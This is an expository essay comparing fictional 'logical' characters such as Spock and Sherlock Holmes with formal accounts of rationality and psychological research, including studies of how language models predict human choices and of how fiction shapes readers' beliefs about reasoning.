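# Rational Characters in Fiction and How People Actually Reason

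## What counts as rational, and the two ways fiction gets it wrong

The fictional reasoner is a stock figure in popular fiction, a character whom the story presents as unusually logical. Examples include the detective Sherlock Holmes, the half-Vulcan science officer Mr Spock of *Star Trek*, and the mastermind whose scheme allows for everything. Philosophers and economists have worked out fairly exact accounts of good reasoning, and psychologists have spent decades measuring how closely ordinary people follow them. The fictional reasoner often matches neither the accounts nor the people, and some of the differences are flaws in his reasoning.

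"The Galileo Seven", a *Star Trek* episode from January 1967, gives an example of this figure. Spock commands a shuttle that has crashed on a planet whose inhabitants have just killed one of his crew with a spear. As DeCandido (2015) recounts in *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch*, a crewman named Boma wants to hit the natives hard so that they think twice about attacking again. Spock accepts the logic but recoils from the killing, so he decides to fire only to frighten them, reasoning that creatures who have never seen an energy weapon ought to run from one. He comes back confident that they have fled. They then kill a second man, and one of them starts pounding on the roof of the shuttle with a rock.

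To tell whether Spock reasoned badly or reasoned well and got unlucky, we need a standard based on more than the outcome.

### The standard

Chater (2025) concedes in *Foundations of Rationality* that rationality is one of the central concepts of cognitive science and also one of the least well defined. The word can loosely mean something like intelligence or reasonableness, but only its narrow sense, following stated norms of reasoning, can be measured.

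The norms cover epistemic and instrumental rationality. Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs that fit the evidence. Instrumental rationality is choosing the actions that best serve one's goals, given one's beliefs, whether the goals are selfish or kind. They usually support each other, but a person can have one without the other. A man who correctly predicts that the river will flood his house and wants to save his furniture, but stays on the sofa, fails at instrumental rationality even though nothing is wrong with his beliefs.

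For beliefs, the central formula is Bayes' rule, which revises the probability of a hypothesis H when evidence E arrives:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a group of 100 professionals has 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Someone draws one person at random and reads out a character sketch that would fit 60% of engineers and 20% of lawyers. It fits 18 of the engineers and 14 of the lawyers, so the chance that the person is an engineer is 18 in 32, or about 56%. If the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers instead, the same sketch would fit 42 engineers and 6 lawyers, and the chance would rise to about 88%. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, which is the share of engineers in the group.

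For choices, the formula is expected utility: the value of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability and added up.

EU = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + …

A holiday example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows where the utilities (the u's) come from. Suppose you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We assign Amsterdam the value 0 and Cardiff the value 1. If you would just as soon have Bangkok as a lottery ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has the same value as the ticket, which is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. These values measure how strongly you prefer one thing to another, and they reflect money only if you care about money.

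The ideal reasoner of formal theory always obeys both formulas. His beliefs are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. *Bayesian Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example of what goes wrong when beliefs are incoherent. Somebody is 75% confident that a claim is true and 30% confident that it is false. If he bets according to his beliefs, he will pay $75 for a ticket that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket that returns $100 if it is false. He will spend $105 and get back $100 whether the claim is true or false.

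The ideal reasoner also revises his beliefs correctly when evidence arrives. He sets the probability of whatever the evidence rules out to zero and scales up the rest in proportion, so if he thought one surviving possibility was twice as likely as another, he still does. His preferences are consistent too. Someone who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok and Amsterdam to Cardiff would trade Amsterdam for Bangkok, then Bangkok for Cardiff, and then pay a little to get Amsterdam back. Philosophers call such a person a money pump. Expected utility is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but it has rivals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four main challenges to it, including aversion to risk.

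The ideal reasoner has no special access to facts, and two ideal reasoners who start from different opinions can look at the same evidence and still disagree. But an ideal reasoner effortlessly works out every logical consequence of what he believes. The statistician Leonard Savage showed how odd this is in a passage from the 1960s, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. He imagined a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that any attempt to build the cost of thinking into the theory would lead to paradox. Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist, had already proposed a different standard, bounded rationality, which judges reasoning by what is achievable with limited time, information and computing power.

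### Shortcuts and biases

People cannot compute everything, so they use heuristics, mental shortcuts that save effort and usually work well enough. When a shortcut repeatedly leads people wrong in the same direction, psychologists call the error a cognitive bias, meaning a systematic rather than random departure of judgement from a stated standard. *Human Rationality in Research* (Hahn, 2026) describes logic, probability theory, decision theory and game theory as "yardsticks" against which researchers measure behaviour, and an answer can be called biased only relative to such a standard. Suppose someone is very sure of a claim but turns down a cheap bet on it because gambling makes her miserable. She has made a mistake if the outcome is measured in dollars, but she may have chosen correctly if it is measured in utility, which counts her misery. Researchers still dispute which yardstick suits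 which task.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, psychologists then at the Hebrew University, developed the best-known research programme on such errors. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people replace hard questions about probability with easier ones. They described three shortcuts: representativeness (judging by resemblance to a typical case), availability (judging by how easily examples come to mind) and adjustment from an anchor (starting from a number already at hand and moving away from it). In one experiment they gave people personality sketches from a supposed group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some heard that the group included 70 engineers, others that it included 30. By Bayes' rule, the odds that any given sketch described an engineer should have been 5.44 times higher in the first case, the same ratio as between the 88% and 56% worked out above once both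 are converted to odds. The two groups of subjects gave essentially the same answers. Even when a sketch of a well-liked married man of 30 called Dick was written to give no clue to his profession, subjects put the chance that he was an engineer at 50% whatever the mix. Yet with no sketch at all, people used the base rate correctly, answering 70% or 30%. Tversky and Kahneman still called the shortcuts "quite useful" in general.

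### Better than the ideal

One way fiction gets rationality wrong is by making a character too good at it. Holmes looks a stranger over and announces his trade and recent travels. The mastermind starts a plan, and every guard and bystander does what it requires at the right moment. These characters combine speed, certainty and success in a way no real person does.

Even an ideal reasoner does not have the fictional detective's certainty. When the reasoner sets eliminated hypotheses to zero and rescales the rest, a hypothesis reaches 100% only if the evidence has eliminated every rival the reasoner took seriously. Clues such as a worn sleeve or a suntan can change the odds a lot, but they rarely rule out every other explanation. A detective can always be certain and right on such evidence only because the author knew the answer before writing the clues.

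Masterminds come from a different source, the "economic man" of older economic models, who has complete information about his options, foresees perfectly what will follow from each, and can work out which is best. The first two are assumptions about what he knows, and skill in reasoning wouldn't supply that knowledge. It seems odd to praise a villain's logic when his plan depends on a particular guard sneezing at 9.14, because that takes perfect foresight.

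### The Straw Vulcan

Other stories make the logical character a fool. TV Tropes, a wiki where fans catalogue storytelling devices, calls this character a Straw Vulcan. He is supposedly logical but is written to reason poorly so that emotion or instinct can win. The name adapts "straw man", a weak version of an opponent's view that a debater sets up to knock down. Julia Galef, co-host of the podcast *Rationally Speaking*, used the term in a talk to a sceptics' conference, and her transcript in *Communicating rationality to the public* remains the fullest account of what is wrong with the character.

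Her first example is Spock on the crashed shuttle. When the natives come back angry, he calls this a "most illogical reaction" because they should have fled after seeing superior weapons. Dr McCoy, the ship's emotional physician, asks whether it ever occurred to him that they might react with anger. Spock replies that he is not responsible for their unpredictability. McCoy retorts that they were "perfectly predictable" to anyone with feeling, and that Spock's precious logic brought the attack down on the crew.

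Galef argues that Spock is irrational to expect others to be rational. He has spent years among people who do not behave that way, so he is ignoring evidence when he keeps predicting that they will, and plans built on bad predictions fail. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, typically makes the same assumption. This makes the mathematics tractable, but it can predict behavior poorly. Hahn notes that people in experiments tend to cooperate more than the theory prescribes.

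The plot does not really support the claim in *Why Spock is Not Rational*, an e-book chapter that draws on Galef's talk, that Spock ignored plenty of evidence that these particular aliens were emotional. When he chose to fire warning shots, he had seen one ambush and knew almost nothing about the natives' motives. TV Tropes' *Straw Vulcan / Star Trek* defends him on this ground, arguing that he wanted to be left alone without needless bloodshed, that nobody could have known the natives would be enraged, and that he made a mistake. This defense seems right about his choice but is less convincing about his confidence. An ideal reasoner facing an unknown species would have given a fair share of probability both to the natives fleeing and to their coming back furious. Such a reasoner might well have fired the same warning shots, but would have posted a better watch afterwards.

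The next fault Galef identifies is waiting for complete information. In "The Immunity Syndrome" (1968), the *Enterprise* meets a black blob in space, and Spock tells Captain Kirk that he has no analysis "due to insufficient information". The example is a little unfair, because Spock is declining to explain the blob, not refusing to act. But the principle still holds, because getting more information takes time or money, or carries risk, and it is sensible to get more only while the benefit is worth it. Galef compares this to paying an extra dollar for a much better sandwich, but not $300 for a slightly better one.

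Galef turns the same point against the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who pictured a rational suitor spending years calculating the probabilities and utilities for each possible wife, only to find that his final choice had married somebody else. Galef answers that a suitor who wanted a wife would have taken the delay into account. She is right about that, but Gigerenzer still has a point about the arithmetic, because Savage could not fit the time and effort of calculating into the theory.

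The third mistake is to distrust intuition. When Kirk checkmates Spock at three-dimensional chess, Spock compliments him on his "illogical approach". Galef objects that an approach that wins at chess cannot sensibly be called an illogical way to play it. She relies on a common division of the mind into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, and argues that a rational person uses whichever suits the task. Chess masters who play many games at once win by recognizing patterns learned over thousands of earlier games. Chater's evidence supports a stronger conclusion than hers. Rational models of the mind do best in areas such as vision and the control of movement, where thinking is at its fastest and least reflective, so equating "intuitive" with "irrational" is wrong even as a rough guide.

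The fourth fault is suppressing emotion. Spock, who believes Kirk is dead, breaks into a smile when Kirk walks in, then composes himself. He later explains the lapse as "quite logical relief" that Starfleet has kept a proficient captain. Galef grants that strong feeling can spoil judgement, as when anxious people overestimate risks. But she argues that people need emotion to have goals. Somebody who cared about no outcome more than any other would have no reason to do anything, however well he reasoned. In the formula, every utility would be the same. (Whether feelings also help people weigh their options is an experimental question.) Galef's fifth and last fault is valuing only what can be quantified, such as money or efficiency, which is why Spock may feel relief about a proficient captain but not joy about a friend. The theory doesn't restrict utility in that way, so a friend's survival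 can have as much utility as anything else.

Writers can hide these faults by rigging the outcome. *Straw Vulcan*, a page on another fan wiki, All The Tropes, describes a standard version. The logical character's proposals all contain something the other characters find objectionable, so the group adopts an emotional plan that ought to fail. The plan succeeds by luck, and the script credits emotion.

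"The Galileo Seven" has a variant. With the shuttle barely in orbit and the *Enterprise* probably gone, Spock dumps the remaining fuel and ignites it as a flare. The ship sees it and rescues the five survivors. Kirk then tries to make Spock admit that this was a purely emotional act, and the crew laugh when he refuses. But Spock is right to refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drifting quietly gives a 1% chance of rescue and the flare gives 10%, but the crew die slightly earlier if the flare fails. The flare has the higher expected utility unless the extra time spent drifting is worth more than about a tenth as much as being rescued.

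### The case for Spock

The label is unfair to Vulcans, as fans of the series have said. Galef points out that Vulcans have emotions and have trained themselves to master them. According to TV Tropes, the original series sometimes uses the caricature and sometimes avoids it. In "Space Seed", Kirk and others romanticise a revived dictator whom Spock correctly sees as a dangerous thug. In "Court Martial", the ship's computer records appear to show that Kirk killed a fellow officer, but Spock continues to believe, correctly, that Kirk is innocent, even though he can at first find no fault in the machine. His reasoning is closer to Bayes' rule than to loyalty overriding evidence, since he has watched Kirk stay calm in mortal danger for years, which makes a panicked killing so improbable that a hidden computer fault becomes the better explanation.

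In the later series *Star Trek: Enterprise*, the Vulcan officer T'Pol mentions that standard practice is to scan a new planet from orbit for a week before anyone lands. Her captain goes straight down, and the air turns out to contain hallucinogens that nearly get people killed. Waiting for information was the better choice because a week's delay would have done little harm.

A fan-compiled list is not a random sample of episodes, so it can't be used to estimate proportions. It does show that "the logical character" varies, even within the series that gave the Straw Vulcan its name. In a single episode, Spock is overconfident about the natives and right about the fuel. The detective is more certain than any evidence could justify. A general claim that fiction overstates rationality would average over these differences and mean little.

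These abilities have different standards. Bayes' rule is the standard for working out a stranger's trade from his boots. The standard for quoting odds, as Spock also does, is calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right, which a viewer can check by counting. Game theory supplies the standard for outwitting an enemy. Hahn warns that tasks which look identical in the mathematics may have little in common as mental processes, so a person who does well at one may do badly at another. To find out whether fiction overstates human reasoning, we therefore have to ask about each ability separately.

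## Why stories make people look more rational, and what audiences believe

An author decides both what is true in a story and what evidence a character will find. This distorts the portrayal of every ability a fictional reasoner has.

Suppose a writer wants her detective to recognise a stranger as a ship's purser, the officer who keeps the accounts on a passenger liner. She starts from the answer and imagines what a purser on shore leave might look like, then gives him ink on his cuff from the ledgers and a sunburn from the deck. In the notation of Bayes' rule, she only has to think about P(E given H), the chance of seeing these clues if the man is a purser, and she can keep inventing clues until she has a pair she likes. Her detective has to work out P(H given E), the chance that a man with these clues is a purser. This is much harder, because plenty of people who have never been to sea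 have inky cuffs and sunburn.

Over the years, a hundred men with inky cuffs and sunburn might call on the detective, five of them pursers and the rest clerks and schoolmasters back from the seaside. If he says "purser" every time, he will be wrong ninety-five times, but the writer tells us about one of the five visits when he is right.

The author can also remove rival explanations. If a friend who reads the draft objects that the man could be a clerk on holiday, she adds a tattoo or takes away the ink. A real investigator cannot change the facts about his visitor, and he can never be sure that he has thought of every explanation. Holmes's best-known maxim is that once you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains must be the truth, however improbable. A commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Rationalist Fiction* (2009), an essay on the blog LessWrong, replied that what remains "is often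 more improbable than your having made a mistake" in eliminating the rest. Another added that the truth may be something you never considered. Holmes rarely has either problem, because his author knows the answer and makes sure he does not overlook it or wrongly rule it out.

Authors also have more time to think than their characters do. A detective may speak for ten seconds, but his author may have spent an afternoon on the speech and revised it over several months, with reference books to hand. The author also decides whether the detective is right. The visitor gasps and asks how he knew, but the author could just as easily have made the visitor a schoolmaster, which would have made the detective wrong even though his reasoning was just as good. Writers who create Straw Vulcans use the same power to make a logical character fail, as when they decided that Spock's warning shots wouldn't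 work.

Another commenter on the same essay defends Holmes's creator, Arthur Conan Doyle. In a typical story, Holmes first startles his client with a deduction and explains it, which gives the reader a template. He then solves the main mystery by the same kind of inference, using details that were in the text all along, so the reader can try to solve it before he does. This is a fair defence of the stories as puzzles. Unlike someone solving a puzzle, though, a real detective has no guarantee that the clues are sufficient or that there is one right answer.

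### Characters who make sense

The people the detective observes also make his work easier. Jack Bickham, who taught professional writing at the University of Oklahoma, explained why in *The 38 Most Common Fiction Writing Mistakes*. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the book at length in *Biases Of Fiction*, a post on his blog *Overcoming Bias*.

Bickham describes a student, Wally, who wrote very dull characters. Wally protested that he had taken them all from real life, and Bickham replied that this was the problem, because a writer has to exaggerate. A loyal person must become an almost unbelievably loyal character, and a slightly impatient person must become one who drums his fingers, interrupts people and nearly explodes.

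Bickham also says that fiction "has to be better than life, clearer and more logical". Real people often act on impulses they do not understand, but a character needs a motive the reader can follow and a prompt the reader can see. A thought that merely occurs to the character is not enough. Coincidences happen all the time in life, but Bickham calls them deadly in fiction because readers refuse to believe them. Characters should determine the outcome by what they want and do. They should talk briefly and logically, preferably two at a time, and if a reader might miss the meaning of a remark, the writer must point it out.

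Fictional characters like these are easier to reason about than real people. Inferring a motive from an action is fairly safe if every action has one clear motive and innocent confusion almost never explains anything. Bickham gives the example of a woman from a poor rural background who becomes president of a great university. He says this can happen in life but would be hard to make believable in a short story. If writers follow that rule, a detective who infers a stranger's upbringing from her present manner will seldom be wrong. A mastermind planning a bank robbery benefits too, because the guards he has studied will act in character and no chance event, such as a bus breaking down outside the bank, will disrupt his plan.

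The fictional reasoner's methods may therefore suit his own world well but would work less well in ours. Bickham was teaching people to sell popular fiction, and his advice isn't evidence of how often published novels follow it. Many literary novels are full of characters who act for no clear reason, but detectives and masterminds appear mostly in the kind of book he was describing.

### Readers look for reasons too

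One might expect readers to find such tidy people strange. They mostly don't, and research on how we interpret each other suggests a reason.

If a woman leaves her house, stops, goes back in and comes out with an umbrella, we conclude that she expects rain and wants to stay dry. We have assumed that her action serves a goal, and worked backwards. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, describe how psychologists model this kind of inference, citing among others a 2009 paper by Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum that treats it as planning in reverse. The usual model starts with a rule for how people choose:

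P(choosing option j) = exp(U_j) / (exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + … + exp(U_n))

Here U_j is the total utility, to the person choosing, of everything in option j. Under the formula, people are rational but a little unreliable. They usually take the better option but sometimes slip. An observer who believes the formula can apply Bayes' rule. He starts with some opinion about what the other person likes, sees a choice, and raises the probability of the preferences that would have made that choice probable.

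As a small example without the slips, suppose each sweet in a shop is equally likely to be worth 1, 2 or 3 to a girl, and that she tosses a coin when two options tie. Before she chooses, there is a 33% chance that the toffee is worth 3 to her. If she takes the toffee over a mint, the chance rises to 56%. If she takes it over a mint and a humbug together, the chance rises to 80%, because only a toffee she really likes could match or beat two other sweets.

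Alan Jern and colleagues tested whether people reason like this in a 2017 experiment. They showed participants 47 choices that another person had made between groups of items, and asked them to rank the choices by how strongly each one suggested that the person liked a particular item. When the items were sweets, the participants' ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the rational model's ranking (1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated). When the items were electric shocks, the correlation was between 0.90 and 0.93, depending on how the researchers measured preference in the model. The participants knew nothing about the model's formula, but they interpreted other people's choices almost exactly as if those people followed it.

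Assuming that people act rationally is usually a good way to understand them, but it can give them too much credit. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, who compared people's own choices between gambles with their predictions of what others would choose. When people sought risk, they predicted that others would seek it less, and when they avoided risk, they predicted that others would avoid it less. The predicted choices were therefore closer than the actual ones to those of somebody who only compares average payoffs.

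Bickham's characters may seem natural, then, because they resemble what we already assume people are like. This is an inference from experiments with sweets and gambles, none of which involved reading a novel.

### A machine that learned from our writing

Liu and colleagues looked for the same assumption in large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing. They took 9,831 problems from an existing collection of choices between gambles, each problem answered by at least 15 people. A typical problem might offer $5 for certain or a 60% chance of $10. The researchers asked several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to predict what a person would choose, sometimes immediately and sometimes by reasoning step by step. They compared the predictions with what people had chosen and with the option that had the higher expected value, or average payoff in dollars.

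| | Correlation with the higher expected value | Correlation with people's real choices |
|---|---|---|
| People's real choices | 0.48 | – |
| GPT-4o, answering immediately | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.94 | 0.61 |

Reasoning improved GPT-4o's predictions of people's choices somewhat, but it brought them much closer to a calculation of average payoffs. The model mostly predicted that people would pick whichever gamble paid more on average. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what the humans had chosen.

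The gap between 0.48 and 0.94 overstates the difference a little. People's choices enter the comparison as percentages (say, 70% took the first gamble), while the expected-value rule always gives a yes or no. Even if a majority had followed the rule on every problem, the correlation would have been only about 0.87 with evenly spread percentages. Expected value is also a narrow idea of rationality. Someone who takes $5 for certain over a 60% chance of $10 earns a dollar less on average, but she may still be maximising expected utility if the certainty is worth more than that to her. The experiment does show that the models expected people to follow average winnings much more consistently than people do.

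Liu and colleagues also gave the models Jern's 47 choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its rankings correlated with people's at 0.97 for the sweets and 0.87 for the shocks. It interpreted people's choices much as people do, even though it predicted them poorly.

Liu and colleagues suggest that language models may overestimate how rational people are because they learn from books, articles and blog posts that have been edited to remove mistakes and bad logic. This would be a larger version of what the novelist does for her detective. They did not test this conjecture, and their own results give some reason to doubt it. If edited text had taught GPT-4o that people maximise their winnings, we would expect its immediate answers to reflect this, but those answers had a correlation of only 0.28 with expected value. The rational predictions appeared when the model had room to calculate.

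A later experiment also points to calculation. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of leading "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a pure payoff maximiser. For leading conversational models, the correlation was below 0.5. For people it was 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles that bring out human departures from payoff maximisation. When they compared closely related versions of the same openly available models, training in mathematical reasoning seemed to be the key difference. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) similarly reports that "thinking" models maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise.

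The models that Liu and colleagues tested date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Most later studies test a model's own choices rather than its predictions of people's choices, and their results are mixed. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) also tested models that are now old, using classic questions with which psychologists had exposed human biases. On questions about beliefs, larger and newer models answered more rationally, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right. On questions about preferences, they answered more like people. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six questions, while the older Claude 2 gave it to one.

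In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. The models were on average more than twice as likely to pick the premium version when the prompt framed the purchase as a treat or an upgrade rather than a routine errand. Context shifts human shoppers' choices in the same direction. The researchers were testing a theory that it does so by making people care more about quality and less about price, but only 26% of the model-prompt combinations showed both changes.

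*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) replaced the human participants in nine published experiments on business decisions with models. The models usually reproduced the original effect, but their answers did not vary in the way people's had. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) includes a case in which a model was less "rational" than people by the textbook definition. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. Teo's survey is only a rough guide, because many of its figures come from the summaries of papers.

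In 2024, some language models assumed people were highly rational on one kind of task, when they could work through the calculations. That isn't enough to show that language models generally see people this way. The evidence about how people see each other is firmer, and it suggests that we assume strangers choose more consistently than we do.

### Generalising from fictional evidence

Hanson suspects that many of our biases come from expecting life to be like fiction, even though readers can enjoy a character who makes perfect sense without expecting to meet one. For example, we imagine that a serious disagreement calls for a frank and dramatic conversation, which he thinks is usually a bad idea. We also feel bad about backing away when we meet resistance, though he thinks this is usually for the best. He offers these as suggestions and does not measure anything.

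Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, made a more detailed argument in 2007 in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. People kept bringing up the *Terminator* films whenever he discussed advanced AI. LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003.

Yudkowsky begins by distinguishing a storyteller's job from a forecaster's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had pointed out that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, because they would be no fun to watch, even though such an extinction may be much more likely than a heroic victory over robot invaders. Yudkowsky says that correcting for biases of this sort would not be enough, because a story has to give a single version of events. He demonstrates with a parody in which the hero boards an alien ship carrying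 a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20%, and a black disc from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45%. An author has to choose one of these, and then choose other details, such as the colour of the walls and who gets eaten.

Every choice makes the story more vivid and less likely. If a scenario contains five independent details and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 33%. But people give the scenario a short name, such as "*The Matrix*", and then ask whether it will happen, as if it were one simple possibility. Yudkowsky measures the evidence needed in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of possibilities. If a scenario is one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely possibilities, you need 100 bits to single it out. After 98 bits, only four candidates are left, and choosing among them is easy. Someone who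 starts by asking whether *The Matrix* will happen has skipped the 98 bits that would justify considering that scenario at all.

Yudkowsky thinks people treat the events in films as if they had happened on another planet rather like ours, and then consult them as history. He doesn't claim that people believe the films. Nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* series. This habit of using fiction as evidence is close to the availability shortcut that Tversky and Kahneman described. Yudkowsky caught himself doing it when somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel while discussing whether brain implants would add much to intelligence. He replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional person's medical condition.

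The argument also applies to fictional reasoners. Yudkowsky describes viewers who have seen a few Borg, the half-machine villains of *Star Trek*, and come to expect anyone with a brain implant to be cold and uncompassionate. A viewer who has seen a lot of Spock may expect the same of anyone who likes to calculate, though neither expectation comes from observing real people.

The psychological evidence for Yudkowsky's argument is weaker than it seemed in 2007. He says that glimpsing a single word can strongly influence people's estimates of probability, and he worries what a two-hour film might do. Since then, researchers have failed to reproduce several famous results about such "priming". But the logical part of his argument doesn't depend on those results. We can't learn from an invented event how often such events occur, except in so far as the author knew something and put it in. Yudkowsky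 allows for this exception, saying that Vinge's decision to write the character that way may deserve some weight, though the character's "experience" deserves none.

Wei Dai replied on LessWrong in 2010 with *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight*. He agreed that fiction can't provide much evidence but argued that it can provide insight, and said that insights from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* had influenced his own life. An ideal reasoner would have no use for insight because he already sees everything that follows from his beliefs, but real people have limited computing power and miss things. A commenter was more precise, saying that an insight is often a hypothesis you had never considered that deserves a probability noticeably above zero. On this view, a novel about a con man can properly add "he may be conning me" to your list of explanations for a stranger's kindness, but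 it isn't evidence of how many kind strangers are con men.

### What readers and viewers pick up

Dai's distinction is sound, but it helps only if readers can take a hypothesis from a story without believing it is as likely as the story makes it seem. One commenter on his post recalled that George Orwell's *1984* had seemed to give him an amazingly useful perspective, but he later decided it had made him too paranoid.

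Experiments on simpler material are discouraging. For *Learning Facts from Fiction* (2003), the psychologists Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger gave people short stories that mentioned facts about the real world, some of them wrong, and later set them a general-knowledge quiz. People used both the true and the false facts in their answers, and they often believed they had known the false ones all along. In a 2006 follow-up, Marsh and Lisa Fazio tried to prevent this. Warning people that the stories contained errors did not reduce their reliance on the errors, and neither did making the stories easier to read. Having readers press a key whenever they noticed an error helped, but they still picked up some of the false facts. This supports Yudkowsky's worry only in part, because getting a capital city wrong is a much smaller mistake than having the wrong idea of how clever people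 think.

An experiment on the television series *Lie to Me* bears more directly on fictional reasoners. The hero is a psychologist who spots liars from fleeting expressions and small gestures far more reliably than real people can. In *The impact of lie to me*, Levine, Serota and Shulman (2010) recruited 108 students. Some watched an episode of the series, some watched *Numb3rs*, a drama in which a mathematician solves crimes, and some watched nothing. The students then judged whether the people in 12 taped interviews were lying. According to Pacific Standard's *In Truth, 'Lie to Me' Breeds Misconceptions*, students who had watched nothing were right about 65.2% of the interviews, the *Numb3rs* viewers about 61.7%, and the *Lie to Me* viewers about 59.5%. The *Lie to Me* viewers had become more suspicious, calling more of the honest people liars without catching more of the actual liars.

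Six of the interviews were honest and six were not. Commenters on Mind Hacks' *entertainingly mislead me* (2011), a blog post about the study, objected that suspicious viewers might have done better than the others if more of the interviews had been lies. But if *Lie to Me* viewers were no better at judging the liars and worse at judging the honest people, adding liars would shrink their disadvantage without turning it into an advantage. Their disadvantage would be larger in ordinary life, where most people tell the truth most of the time.

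A more serious limit is that the effect is small. Across 12 interviews, the best and worst groups differed by an average of about two-thirds of one correct judgment. The two groups that watched television differed by less than half that, so part of the drop could come from watching any crime drama. The students took the test soon after watching one episode, so we can learn little from it about people who have followed the series for years. Levine and colleagues also worried that viewers would overrate their own ability to spot lies and, as jurors, trust police methods too much, but the published accuracy figures do not measure either effect.

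Lawyers have a similar worry about *CSI*, the American series in which forensic scientists solve nearly every crime in the laboratory. The supposed "CSI effect" is that jurors who watch such programmes expect scientific proof in every case and acquit when they don't get it. One commenter at Mind Hacks, who says he works in criminal law, calls the effect definite, but the research is less clear. In 2006 Donald Shelton, a judge in Michigan, and two colleagues surveyed about a thousand people who had come for jury duty. Nearly half expected scientific evidence in every criminal case, and *CSI* viewers expected more of it than others. But viewers were hardly more likely than anyone else to say they would acquit without it. Shelton suspected that real advances in technology had raised everyone's expectations. In 2007 N. J. Schweitzer and Michael Saks gave 48 students a trial transcript that included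 weak forensic evidence from a hair sample. Viewers of forensic dramas were more critical of the evidence than non-viewers. Fewer of them would have convicted, but with so few students that difference could easily have been chance. Television seems to change what people expect from a forensic scientist, but nobody has shown convincingly that it changes verdicts.

### Stories that try to teach the method

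If stories can teach bad ideas about reasoning, they might also teach good ones. In *Rationalist Fiction*, Yudkowsky set three conditions for a story that does this. The hero must not be a freak of nature, and must have learned techniques that other people in his world also use. The author must tell the reader what some of those techniques are. And the reader must follow the hero's thoughts as he applies them, instead of hearing a triumphant explanation afterwards. Yudkowsky thinks Holmes fails because he finds the right clues as if by magic, and nobody can learn to do the same from reading about him. Yudkowsky could think of only two works of science fiction or fantasy that met all three conditions. One was A. E. van Vogt's *Null-A* series, whose hero has trained in a real system called General Semantics, though in the novels it turns people into superheroes. The other was Marc Stiegler's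 *David's Sling*.

The following year he began to write one himself. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he published online in instalments from 2010 to 2015, Harry grew up with an Oxford professor and arrives at the school of magic determined to investigate magic scientifically. In an early chapter, he gives Hermione, his future friend, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised for an experiment. Harry has a rule in mind, and the numbers 2, 4, 6 obey it. Hermione can propose other sets of three numbers, and he will say whether they obey it too. She forms a theory, tests it only on sets that fit the theory, hears "yes" each time and announces the wrong rule. The right one is any three numbers in increasing order. She would have found this out if she had tried a set that her theory ruled out, a lesson readers can use right away.

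A blogger who wrote as su3su2u1 and described himself as a physicist went through the book chapter by chapter and complained that Harry talks about science much more than he practises it. Harry also fits Yudkowsky's first condition poorly, because he is a prodigy and the plot eventually traces some of his gifts to a magical imprint of the villain's mind. When he does run an experiment on magic, the author has already decided the result, so he has the same protection as the detective who says "purser".

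Readers may also feel that they have learned a skill when they haven't. Commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, one admirer of R. Scott Bakker's *Prince of Nothing* novels, whose hero is a superhuman reasoner, writes that the books give him a strong sense that he could do the same, "which remains right up until I actually try". Another commenter says that *Methods of Rationality* led him to study rationality for a couple of months, and that he has already benefited greatly. We can't tell from either comment whether anyone's reasoning improved, and people who finish a very long online novel about rationality were probably already interested in the subject. No published trial seems to have tested the book's effect on its readers. A trial could follow the design of the *Lie to Me* experiment by randomly assigning people to read the chapter with the number puzzle, a chapter of some other novel, or nothing,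 and a month later giving them a problem that looks different but calls for the same habit.

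## Reading facts from small clues: Sherlock Holmes and real inference

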